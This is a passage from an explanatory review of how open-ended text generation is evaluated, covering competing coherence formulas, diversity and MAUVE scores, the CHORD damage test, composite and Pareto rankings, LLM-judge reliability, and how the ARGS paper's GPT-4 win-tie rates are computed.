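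Su and colleagues report scores for three continuations of a passage in which two reviewers criticise a video game. The passage ends just as the second reviewer, Buchanan, is about to describe the controls. Beam search, one of the decoding methods, keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one.

| Decoding method | What the continuation contains | Diversity | Coherence |
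|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | The same complaint about simplistic graphics, over and over | 0.02 | 0.605 |
| Nucleus sampling | Buchanan is pleased with the game's reviews and praises its puzzles | 0.98 | 0.597 |
| Contrastive search | The game becomes Tetris, and the film critic Roger Ebert comments on it | 0.98 | 0.626 |

Su and colleagues say the nucleus text scored low because it contradicts the opening, where Buchanan is a critic of the game. But its score differs from the useless loop's by only 0.008. The highest-scoring text brings in Tetris, which the opening never mentions, and a film critic's view of it.

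### Looping text scores above varied text

The same pattern appears in averages over many passages. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 32 tokens of a passage and had it write the next 128. They scored both the model's continuations and the human-written ones.

| Text | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
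| Greedy decoding | 0.04 | 0.587 |
| Beam search | 0.03 | 0.585 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.94 | 0.577 |
| Contrastive search | 0.24 | 0.599 |
| Contrastive search, after extra training | 0.95 | 0.610 |
| Human | 0.95 | 0.644 |

Human text has the highest coherence score, which supports the formula. But greedy decoding scores higher than nucleus sampling, even though its diversity of 0.04 shows that its output is mostly loops. This is probably because a loop never moves away from its first sentence, which is usually close to the prompt, while sampled text drifts.

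Five graders also rated texts from 1 to 5 for consistency with the opening. They rated human text and the output of three differently trained versions of the small model, each with nucleus sampling and contrastive search, but not greedy or beam-search text. The graders and the formula rank these seven kinds of text in almost the same order. The main exception is contrastive search without the extra training, which ranks third by the formula and fifth by the graders. It is also by far the most repetitive of the seven, with a diversity of 0.24.

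These results make small differences in coherence hard to interpret. Greedy loops scored 0.010 higher than nucleus text, and plain greedy decoding scored 0.018 higher than ARGS-greedy on LLaMA. The two tests used different prompts and models, but worse text can clearly score higher by a margin of this size. A very low score, such as the 0.025 for the irrelevant ARGS answers from Gemma3-4B, is more informative.

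### Other formulas with the same name

Su soon adopted a different formula. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, define coherence as the average log-probability of the generated tokens under a separate language model:

coherence = (1/n) × Σ log P(token i | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the continuation. For each of these tokens, the separate model computes a probability given the prompt and the text so far. A probability is never above 1, so its logarithm is never above 0, and scores closer to 0 mean more predictable text. Su and Collier used three sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta, in case one model's biases distorted the results.

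GPT-2-large continued the openings of web pages using several decoding methods. The scores below are from the largest OPT model used, which has 13 billion parameters. The last column converts each score into a typical probability per token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Decoding method | Diversity | Coherence (log-probability) | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.04 | −0.46 | 63% |
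| Greedy decoding | 0.05 | −0.60 | 55% |
| Contrastive search | 0.93 | −1.56 | 21% |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.94 | −2.94 | 5% |

The two methods that get stuck in loops have by far the best scores. In one example, beam search writes a sentence about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and then repeats it almost unchanged until the text ends. After a copy or two, a language model can predict the rest of the loop with near certainty. Su and Collier cite earlier research that found each repetition makes the next more probable.

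Suppose, for example, that a sentence has an average log-probability of −2.0 the first time it appears and −0.1 in each of four copies. The score for the whole text is (−2.0 − 4 × 0.1)/5 = −0.48. Adding four useless copies has raised the score from −2.0 to nearly that of beam search in the table.

Su and Collier recognise that repetition causes the high scores of greedy decoding and beam search. They draw their conclusions about coherence by comparing contrastive search with the sampling methods, whose diversity is similar. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it only works when diversity is reported alongside coherence. Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Search*, likewise found that some settings of contrastive search produced very low diversity and "excessively high coherence". They looked for settings that scored close to human text rather than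 for the highest score.

Quamar and colleagues use a third formula, which leaves out the prompt. They compute an embedding for each sentence of the answer, take the cosine between each embedding and the next, and average the results. A one-sentence answer has no pair to compare, so it gets no score. The formula measures how smoothly an answer moves from one sentence to the next, so an answer that stays on the wrong subject can still score well.

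The coherence score can fall when the reward rises. In their own results on school maths problems, the unsteered DeepSeek-7B model had the lowest average reward, 0.11, but the highest coherence, 0.53. Best-of-N raised the reward to 0.31, while coherence fell to 0.34. A correct solution may well move between quite different sentences as it goes from the facts to the calculation to the result.

The three formulas also respond differently to an answer that repeats one sentence without end.

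| Formula | Possible scores | Score for one sentence repeated endlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of prompt and answer | −1 to 1 | Depends mainly on how close the sentence is to the prompt |
| Average log-probability | 0 or lower | Close to 0, the maximum |
| Average cosine of adjacent sentences | −1 to 1 | 1, the maximum |

The *DNAlign* score, which uses a preferred answer instead of the prompt, is a fourth version. Scores can't be converted between versions, because a log-probability of −1.56 and a cosine of 0.610 measure different properties of a text, and the two cosine formulas compare different pairs of texts. Scores from the same formula also depend on the prompts and the model. ARGS scored 0.526 with LLaMA on HH-RLHF and 0.390 with OPT on Reddit-style questions, but the lower score doesn't show that its answers to the Reddit-style questions were worse.

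The shared name has caused confusion within one paper. Garces Arias and colleagues define coherence as average log-probability under OPT, but credit the definition to the 2022 paper that used SimCSE. The coherence scores in their main results are all negative, as they should be, because an average log-probability can't be positive. But a table of examples reprints the video-game passages with coherence scores of 0.605, 0.597 and 0.626, which are the cosines that Su and colleagues published.

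### Damaging good text on purpose

A direct way to find out what a metric responds to is to take good text, introduce a known error and see whether the score changes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, did this with 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit. They damaged the passages in nine ways:

- **Contradiction:** a rewritten sentence conflicts with another that stays in the passage.
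- **Causal reversal:** cause and effect change places.
- **Broken transition:** a fluent sentence doesn't follow from what comes before it.
- **Topic drift:** a sentence turns to an unrelated subject.
- **Sentence permutation:** sentences appear in the wrong order.
- **Word shuffle:** words within a sentence appear in the wrong order.
- **Repetition:** sentences appear twice.
- **Machine mix:** sentences from weak text generators replace some of the originals.
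- **Document mix:** sentences from unrelated human documents replace some of the originals.

A language model made the first four kinds of edit, rewriting between one and three sentences per passage. Simple programs made the rest.

A metric's score might change because a passage was reworded, not because an error was added. As a control, Liu and colleagues had the same language model paraphrase up to three sentences per passage. A metric passes the test only if the errors change its score more than the paraphrases do.

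The metrics in this test compare a whole collection of texts with a collection of human ones. To put them on a common scale, Liu and colleagues first measured how much each metric varies between random samples of undamaged human text. They then computed

z = (s − μ) / σ

where s is the metric's result for the edited collection, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its results for the human samples. They counted a kind of damage as detected if its z was reliably higher than that of the paraphrases, meaning that a 95% confidence interval for the difference lay above zero.

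The table shows results for the two hardest kinds of damage, with three sentences rewritten where possible. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and word entropy measures how varied its vocabulary is. MAUVE, FBD and MMD compare the distributions of embeddings from two collections of text, and the names in brackets are the models that produce the embeddings.

| Metric | Contradiction | Causal reversal | Paraphrase (control) |
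|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Word entropy | 0.6 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| MAUVE (GPT-2) | 27.6 | 23.1 | 27.3 |
| MAUVE (ELECTRA) | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| FBD (BERT) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD (MiniLM) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| CHORD | 84.3 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

None of the six existing metrics detected contradictions or reversed causes. MAUVE with GPT-2 had a response of 27.6 to contradictions, but its response to the control, harmless paraphrases, was almost the same. Without that control, MAUVE would have appeared to detect contradictions.

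Liu and colleagues computed perplexity in this test by averaging the log-probability of each passage's tokens and reversing the sign. This is nearly the same quantity as Su and Collier's coherence score, except that GPT-2 supplies the probabilities and there is no separate prompt. If perplexity doesn't separate contradictions from paraphrases, the coherence score based on OPT probably doesn't either, though a larger model might do somewhat better.

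Perplexity did detect repetition, with a z of 62.4 for repetitive text against 1.4 for the paraphrases. Liu and colleagues measured distance from human text in either direction, so overly predictable text counted as abnormal. When researchers instead treat a higher log-probability as better, the same predictability raises the score.

### How CHORD works

CHORD, the metric that Liu and colleagues propose, places each passage inside a short prompt with an instruction to summarize it in one word, considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, processes the prompt without generating the word. CHORD uses the model's internal state at the last token, a list of 5,120 numbers from the third-to-last layer. The idea is that, just before answering, the model has to condense information about the passage into that state.

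CHORD then compares the lists for the generated passages, g, with those for the human passages, h:

CHORD = average k(g, g′) + average k(h, h′) − 2 × average k(g, h)

The function k measures the similarity of two lists as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ here sets the scale. It is 1 for identical lists and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. If generated and human passages are spread over the same region, the three averages cancel and the score is close to zero. If the generated passages gather elsewhere, their similarity to the human ones falls and the score rises. The score is the MMD from the table, so the main difference between CHORD and the MiniLM version is where the lists of numbers come from.

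CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage when the damage was heaviest. Further tests show that this result depends mostly on the internal states rather than the distance formula. Liu and colleagues detected only three kinds when they kept the formula but took the internal states from GPT-2 instead of Qwen, and again detected all nine when they used Qwen's internal states with MAUVE's distance.

The prompt also needs a capable model. With GPT-2-XL (about 1.6 billion parameters), the coherence prompt responded more strongly to paraphrases than to damage in 27 of 40 test conditions. Qwen3.5-27B detected the damage in 38 of the 40. The nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 missed reversed causes even at the heaviest level of damage.

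CHORD did not detect a milder version of the same error, in which only one sentence per passage had a reversed cause. Its response was 6.5, barely above the 6.0 for the most heavily paraphrased passages. The paper also uses the term "causal reversal" loosely. One of its examples changes "You may opt out at any time" to "opt in", which reverses the meaning of the sentence but involves no cause and effect.

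Liu and colleagues repeated the language-model edits with a Mistral model to check whether CHORD, which contains a Qwen model, was only recognising the style of the Qwen model that made the original edits. CHORD detected 11 of the 12 combinations of error and severity, compared with 10 of 12 with the Qwen edits, so a shared style doesn't explain the result.

### Agreement with human rankings

Artificial errors may not resemble the ones that models make, so Liu and colleagues also compared CHORD with human judgments from a 2021 study of MAUVE. In that study, people read pairs of texts and chose the one that was more interesting, made more sense or seemed more human. The texts came from people and from eight GPT-2 setups, which combined four model sizes with two decoding methods. Liu and colleagues ranked the eight setups by 3,240 of these judgments and by each metric. They then computed the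 rank correlation between the human ranking and each metric's ranking, which is 1 when the two match exactly.

| Metric | Interesting | Makes sense | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| FBD (BERT) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| MMD (MiniLM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MAUVE (ELECTRA) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MAUVE (GPT-2) | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

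CHORD has the highest correlation with human judgments on the two questions closest to coherence, but its lead is small. On whether a text makes sense, CHORD's ranking of the eight setups matches people's on 27 of the 28 pairs, and FBD's matches on 26.

FBD didn't detect any contradictions or reversed causes in the damage test, yet its correlation with human rankings of the eight GPT-2 setups was still 0.93. The setups probably differ in much cruder ways, which a metric can detect without being sensitive to logic. A high correlation with human rankings therefore doesn't show that a metric would detect contradictions, and the damage test is better evidence on that point.

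A second comparison used more varied generators. Four of them gradually refine a whole passage instead of writing it token by token, and their output is often fluent within a phrase but makes no sense as a paragraph. MAUVE placed two of these four closer to human text than either GPT-2 model tested, while CHORD placed all four further away. Two annotators then compared 60 pairs of human and machine texts without knowing which was which. They preferred the human text in 89% of judgments against the four refinement models, but in only 48% against GPT-2, with 20% ties. The sample is small, with ten pairs per generator, but the difference between the two groups is large and consistent with CHORD's results.

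### What the damage test implies for SimCSE

Liu and colleagues didn't test the ARGS coherence score. Their passages have no separate prompt, and they didn't use SimCSE. The closest evidence comes from three newer, much larger embedding models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tried them with no instruction, with an instruction to find similar text, and with an instruction to represent the passage's logical coherence and the order of its ideas.

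All three responded slightly more to reversed causes than to paraphrases, but never reliably enough to count as a detection. They detected contradictions only with some of the instructions. Asking for coherence didn't consistently help, although it did make them respond more strongly to broken transitions.

It would be surprising if SimCSE, an older and smaller model, did better, though the comparison isn't exact. A contradiction could shift each answer's embedding, and so change its cosine with the prompt, without changing the spread of the whole collection. But the average score would fall only if those shifts pointed mostly away from the prompts, and there's no obvious reason why they should.

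CHORD isn't a ready replacement. It needs a collection of human texts of the same type and length, and according to the CHORD paper, scores are comparable only if the model, the prompt and the human texts stay the same. It also gives one score for a whole set of answers, so it could show that steered answers as a group had moved away from human writing, but not which of them contradicted themselves or whether any particular answer fitted its prompt.

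Asking a language model directly is simpler. Liu and colleagues asked the same Qwen3.5-27B to rate each passage's coherence from 0 to 10. They also had it rate coherence using G-Eval, an existing method that gives the model a list of evaluation steps and averages the possible ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities.

| Method, all with Qwen3.5-27B | Contradiction | Causal reversal | Paraphrase (control) |
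|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, 0 to 10 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| G-Eval, 1 to 5 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| CHORD | 84.3 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

Both judges detected all nine kinds of damage at the heaviest level. CHORD responds several times more strongly to the errors, which is useful for finding small differences between collections, but the judges hardly responded to paraphrases. The judges also rate each passage separately, so the same method could be applied to a single answer and its prompt. However, these results are averages over hundreds of passages with up to three damaged sentences each, and they don't show how often a judge is right about an individual passage.

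## How are separate scores combined into a judgement of quality?

Texts often rank differently on reward, diversity and coherence, so comparing them requires some idea of overall quality. Researchers have used "quality" to mean one overall rating from a person, ratings for several attributes, or likeness to human writing.

*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) asked for one overall rating rather than separate ratings for each attribute, because earlier research had found that people's scores for different attributes are highly correlated, even in careful studies. Crowd workers read seven stories with the same opening: five written by models, one written by a person, and one that had been deliberately damaged. They rated each story from 1 to 5, taking off points for repetitive plots, unrelated events and conflicting logic. Guan and colleagues rejected a worker's ratings if the human-written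 story scored below 4 or the damaged one above 2, which removed 39% of submissions for five-sentence stories and 75% for longer ones.

Research on summaries usually scores different aspects of quality separately. SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries, has scores for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance.

### Likeness to human writing

Likeness to human writing is cheaper to measure, since a program can compare texts without any ratings. The simplest measure is perplexity:

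perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens, and the probabilities usually come from a separate language model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. Reversing the sign of the log-probability version of coherence and taking the exponential gives perplexity. If both measures use the same model and prompt, Su and Collier's coherence of −0.46 for beam search corresponds to a perplexity of 1.6, and their −2.94 for nucleus sampling corresponds to 18.9.

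*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) argues that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, because repetitive text has very low perplexity and random words have very high perplexity. In its tests, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, and text generated with the best setting of nucleus sampling had a perplexity of 13.13.

Bad text can also match human perplexity. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) filled the first 15% of each text with random tokens, then chose the rest to bring the text's perplexity back to the human level. The result was within 0.05 of human perplexity, while text from nucleus sampling was 1.54 away.

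MAUVE, the metric they proposed, compares two whole collections of text. It responds both when a model writes things that people wouldn't and when it never writes some of the things that people do. GPT-2 turns every text into an embedding, and an algorithm sorts the human and machine embeddings together into clusters, 500 by default. P is the share of human texts in each cluster and Q the share of machine texts. MAUVE then blends the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and for every λ between 0 and 1 plots the point

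( exp(−c × KL(Q, R)), exp(−c × KL(P, R)) )

KL(Q, R) is the sum of q × log(q/r) over the clusters. It is zero when Q and R are the same and grows as they diverge. The blend R is needed because comparing P and Q directly can give an infinite result when a cluster contains texts from only one side. The constant c is normally 5. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, and it equals 1 only if P and Q are identical.

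Suppose there are two clusters, with human texts split evenly between them and all the machine texts in one. With λ at 0.5, R has 75% of its weight in the shared cluster and 25% in the other. The divergence from R is 0.29 for the machine texts and 0.14 for the human texts, which gives the point (0.24, 0.49). The area under the curve for all values of λ is about 0.28, so a model that misses half of what people write scores far below 0.5.

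On web text, Pillutla and colleagues got a MAUVE of 0.02 for greedy decoding, 0.94 for nucleus sampling and 0.06 for the text with the random opening. People also judged text from eight GPT-2 setups, and the CHORD study later reused those judgments. MAUVE's ranking of the setups had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ranking for human-likeness, compared with 0.81 for perplexity. That result seems fragile, because Liu and colleagues got a negative correlation from the same judgments with GPT-2 embeddings.

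### MAUVE preferred one method and people the other

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compares two different methods with similar names. Contrastive decoding runs a large and a small model side by side, excludes tokens that are unlikely under the large model, and picks the remaining token whose probability is highest in the large model relative to the small one.

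Both methods used GPT2-XL to continue passages from news, Wikipedia articles and stories. Four graders then saw pairs of continuations for 150 prompts, in random order, and chose the one they thought a human was more likely to have written, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness. MAUVE appears here as a percentage.

| Domain | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | People chose decoding | People chose search |
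|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32.0% | 67.0% |

In all three domains, contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE, while contrastive search scored higher on diversity and log-probability coherence. People preferred contrastive search by about two to one. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE doesn't accurately reflect human preferences, and that a balance of diversity and coherence reflects them better.

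Su helped to invent contrastive search, but the graders came from an outside company, and the margin is large. Length may explain part of the gap. The continuations ran up to 256 tokens, but MAUVE was computed on only the first 128, so its score couldn't reflect any repetition that began later. One of the contrastive decoding examples starts as a passable account of a battle in Korea and ends by repeating the word "company".

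MAUVE scores also matched human preferences in some comparisons. In earlier tests that Su and Xu cite, people preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling on news by 71% to 25%, and contrastive decoding also had the higher MAUVE score. The safest interpretation is that MAUVE can separate very different methods but can't reliably rank good ones.

### A weighted composite

A more direct approach is to put the separate scores into a single formula. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, propose one called Q*Text:

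Q*Text = Σ wᵢ × Mᵢ × exp(−αᵢ × (Mᵢ − μᵢ)²) / Σ wᵢ

The three M values are perplexity, log-probability coherence and diversity. Each is rescaled from 0 for the worst text in the collection to 1 for the best, with low perplexity counting as good. The weight w sets how much a score matters, μ is a target value, and α controls how fast the credit falls with distance from the target. The exponential is meant to stop extreme texts, such as loops, from winning on one score alone.

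Garces Arias and colleagues searched for the nine parameters that gave the highest correlation with human ratings, and reached 0.55.

| Score | Weight w | Target μ | Penalty strength α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.586 | 0.458 | 2.579 |
| Coherence | 0.834 | 0.000 | 1.496 |
| Diversity | 3.853 | 0.854 | 7.370 |

Diversity has 73% of the total weight. The coherence target is zero, but the formula also multiplies by the coherence score itself, so the credit for coherence rises until the rescaled score reaches 0.58. Above that, more predictable text gets a lower composite score. The search probably produced this penalty because the most predictable texts in the ratings were the repetitive ones.

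The composite score has three weaknesses. Perplexity and coherence both measure predictability, so the sum counts predictability twice. The rescaling depends on the collection, so adding one extreme text can change every other text's score. None of the three inputs checks facts. One prompt describes an officer's postings in the 1940s. A GPT2-XL continuation gives him a career at an American army headquarters in Kansas and then an air base in Germany. It scores 86.69, close to the 87.33 for the human continuation, which has him as Director of Operations and Intelligence. The formula does catch the failures it was built for, giving both gibberish and a looping list of regiments a score of 0.02.

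### How well do the scores track human ratings?

*Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) compared Q*Text with simpler scores on the same texts. A Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters generated 250 texts by continuing 50 news and Wikipedia passages with each of five decoding methods. Two people rated the overall quality of each machine text from 1 to 5.

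Some scores use curves that show how diversity and coherence develop over a text, since both can be computed after every token. Garcés Arias compared each machine curve with the curves of 50 human texts, using an algorithm that stretches one curve to fit another before measuring the distance between them. Coherence here is again average log-probability, so it measures how predictable the text is, not how logical.

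The table gives rank correlations with the mean of the two ratings.

| Score | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q*Text, without tuning | 0.612 | 0.510 to 0.677 |
| Alignment with human diversity curves | 0.536 | 0.442 to 0.615 |
| Final diversity | 0.511 | 0.383 to 0.615 |
| Alignment with human coherence curves | 0.146 | 0.012 to 0.285 |

The simple repetition formula does nearly as well as the more elaborate comparison with human curves, and coherence contributes little. The final coherence score correlated negatively with both raters' scores (−0.23 and −0.05), as one would expect if the most predictable texts were repetitive.

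Q*Text has the highest correlation, but its lead of 0.076 over diversity alignment is uncertain, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.141. This version of Q*Text sets every weight and penalty strength to 1 and every target to 0.5. With those values, a higher M always raises the composite, even above 0.5, so 0.5 is not a real target. The composite works much like an average of the three scores in which improvements near the top of the scale count for less.

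The ratings are a weak standard because the two raters agreed only weakly. Their weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.324. They were within one point of each other on 83% of texts, but that leaves a lot of room to disagree on a five-point scale. Final diversity had a correlation of 0.56 with one rater's ratings and 0.28 with the other's. A third rater could easily change the order of the scores in the table, and the intervals don't include that uncertainty.

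The study used only one generator and two raters, but it suggests that repetition accounted for a good part of what the raters disliked in these texts. Differences between decoding methods don't fully explain this. In a rerun on the first 128 tokens of 115 texts, diversity kept a correlation of 0.50 after Garcés Arias removed the average differences between methods. The result may not carry over to aligned chatbots, which repeat themselves less. Diversity hardly varied among the nine methods that Wang and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B, so it could explain little of any difference in quality there.

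The study also includes a small test of MAUVE, which ranked nucleus sampling last even though it was the most highly rated decoding method. However, each collection had only 50 texts, compared with 5,000 in Pillutla and colleagues' experiments.

### Comparing methods without weights

Any composite score needs weights, and different weights can produce different winners. A Pareto comparison doesn't use weights. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If each method is better on at least one score, the comparison doesn't rank them.

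On the fine-tuned LLaMA model in the ARGS paper, none of the six methods dominates another. ARGS-greedy has the highest reward, contrastive search the highest diversity and top-k sampling the highest coherence. In each of the 15 possible pairs, each method beats the other on at least one of these scores.

The results are clearer on the original model, where ARGS-greedy dominates plain greedy decoding, and ARGS-stochastic dominates greedy decoding, top-k sampling (with a tie on coherence) and contrastive search. Neither version of ARGS dominates nucleus sampling, which has the highest diversity, so there is still no overall winner. On the smaller OPT model, ARGS dominates both PPO and DPO, although the default settings used for PPO weaken that result.

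The Pareto test can mislead because it counts any deficit, however small. On the fine-tuned model, ARGS-stochastic leads top-k sampling by 1.08 points of reward and trails by 0.011 in diversity and 0.026 in coherence. Either deficit is enough to stop the test from ranking ARGS-stochastic higher, even though small differences in coherence are hard to interpret. Adding more scores makes this worse, because each gives the weaker method another chance to score higher on something.

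Garces Arias and colleagues combined six models with 59 decoding settings, giving 354 methods, and compared their continuations of 1,314 Wikipedia passages on perplexity, coherence and diversity. One method dominated the other on at least 90% of the passages in only 75 of the 62,481 pairs of methods.

### Partial rankings

A partial ranking allows for this by ordering only the methods that the scores can separate. Each passage yields one such ranking, which leaves 1,314 to summarise. Garces Arias and colleagues measure how central a ranking is by taking small groups of the observed rankings and checking whether it lies between them, meaning that it includes every ordering they all share and only orderings that appear in at least one of them. The more groups it lies between, the more central it is.

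For four of the best methods, the most central ranking left all four unordered, which Garces Arias and colleagues take as evidence that the methods are incomparable. But that ranking occurred on only one of the 1,314 passages, while the most common ranking, which occurred on 646, was the least central. This can happen because the measure uses frequency only as a weight, but most readers would learn more from a count of how often each ranking occurred.

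The same paper also fits an extended Bradley–Terry model, which produces a full ranking. It gives each method a strength π and estimates the chance that method i beats method j as

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν × √(πᵢ × πⱼ))

A method wins on a passage if its text dominates the other method's text. Any other result counts as a tie, and ν reflects how common ties are. This model tends to rank beam search high, while Q*Text ranks it near the bottom, although both use the same three scores. Few texts beat beam search on predictability, so few can dominate it, but Q*Text penalises its repetition heavily. Human ratings in the 2026 study support the low ranking. Beam search had the lowest average rating of the five methods, 2.00, compared with 2.69 for nucleus sampling and 3.26 for human text.

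### Scoring one attribute at a time

A language model can also rate the attributes directly. G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues used in their damage test, uses a separate prompt for each attribute. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) uses G-Eval's prompts to rate fluency from 1 to 3 and coherence from 1 to 5. The definitions vary as much as the formulas do. With a coherence prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), the judge rates how well an answer is structured and organised without seeing the user's question, so an orderly answer to the wrong question could score 5.

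Separate ratings are informative only if they respond to different things, a property known as discriminant validity. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this by making 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, each meant to worsen one attribute without affecting unrelated ones. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which attributes each edit should affect. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 deducted for three of the edits.

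| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Fluency | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 3.27 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.80 | 3.68 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the coherence score almost eight times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order, which is the kind of damage coherence is supposed to cover. A false fact lowered a text's grammar score nearly as much as its contradiction score. GPT-4 detected the intended damage more often than GPT-3.5 did, but it was worse at ignoring damage unrelated to the attribute being scored. Telling the models to use only the stated criterion improved the results slightly and inconsistently.

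Researchers still write such instructions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs its fluency judge to ignore relevance and informal wording, and its relevance judge to ignore fluency. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows the judge one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid a halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one attribute affects judgements of the others. Newer models may follow these instructions better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

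Recent judges still have trouble scoring individual attributes. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares ratings by Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5 with those of experts on 320 summaries from SummEval. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For both judges, agreement with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency it was worse than chance, at −0.42 and −0.11. The instructions may partly explain the fluency results. They called for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the set is in lower case, so the judges may have marked summaries down for missing capitals that the experts ignored.

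People don't separate attributes cleanly either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures the halo effect in essay marking as the correlation left between attribute scores after a statistical model removes what they would share anyway. Twelve model judges averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. One group of trained human markers had correlations between 0.00 and 0.07, while another reached 0.26. The model judges' halo effect was stronger than the human average in a first comparison, but weaker when they rated the same attributes of the same essays as the people had. Some of the model judges' apparent confusion between attributes may therefore come from comparing different rating tasks.

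Even clean attribute scores would have to be combined. In their GPT-4 evaluation, Khanov and colleagues leave that step to the judge. Their prompt lists helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and insightfulness, and GPT-4 gives a single score from 1 to 10. How much weight it gives each quality can't be determined from that score.

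## How is a win–tie rate computed, and what does a given figure mean?

Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS had a win–tie rate of 64.33% against greedy decoding, with GPT-4 as the judge. This means that ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the comparisons and lost the other 35.67%. The paper doesn't report wins and ties separately, so we can't tell which method won more often.

### From two answers to one percentage

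Khanov and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from the HH-RLHF test set. For each one, GPT-4 saw the prompt with an answer from ARGS-greedy and an answer from the baseline, and scored each answer from 1 to 10. The answers appeared in random order, so a bias toward the first answer wouldn't always help the same method. Equal scores are a tie, and a higher score for ARGS-greedy is a win regardless of the margin, so 9 against 2 counts the same as 8 against 7.

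The prompt follows one that the developers of Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot, wrote for the same purpose. The main text of the ARGS paper includes insightfulness among the criteria, but the prompt in the appendix has depth, creativity and level of detail instead. "Level of detail" appears twice in the prompt, once among the three qualities to rate and once in a longer list of factors to consider.

Model judges already tend to favour longer answers, and the instructions here encourage this by rewarding detail. In several of the paper's examples, the greedy answer is one or two short sentences and the ARGS answer is a full paragraph. The instructions probably help ARGS in such cases, whether or not the detail is good.

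GPT-4 writes the two scores on the first line and then explains them. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation can't influence the scores.

### Answers that stop mid-sentence

The ARGS tests cap answers at 128 tokens, so some are cut off. The original prompt doesn't mention the cap, so GPT-4 may mark these answers down for being unfinished. This would mostly hurt methods that produce long answers.

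In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CARDS, a method that builds an answer from short segments and tends to reject those with a low reward. They say that they follow the ARGS prompt for win–tie rates, but they also instruct the judge not to lower the score of an answer that appears cut off because of a length limit, and to disregard any earlier exchanges in the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe their 2026 prompt as the same as the ARGS one, but it contains both of these extra instructions.

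The instruction about length is sensible, but it can't supply the missing text. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user is nervous about presenting at a first academic conference. The baseline's answer is cut off while it is still planning what to tell the user. The judge has to compare it with an answer that has already started giving advice. With a higher length cap, the baseline might have given good advice too.

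The instruction to disregard earlier exchanges is harder to defend. For example, the greedy answer about job interviews is bad mainly because it asks a question the user has just answered, and a judge that followed the instruction would miss this.

### The four ARGS results

The table shows GPT-4's results for ARGS-greedy on the fine-tuned LLaMA model. The last column shows how far ARGS was ahead on average reward.

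| Baseline | Win–tie rate | Wins and ties, out of 300 | Losses | Lead in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 64.33% | 193 | 107 | 1.14 |
| Contrastive search | 62.00% | 186 | 114 | 1.63 |
| Nucleus sampling | 55.33% | 166 | 134 | 1.76 |
| Top-k sampling | 54.33% | 163 | 137 | 1.40 |

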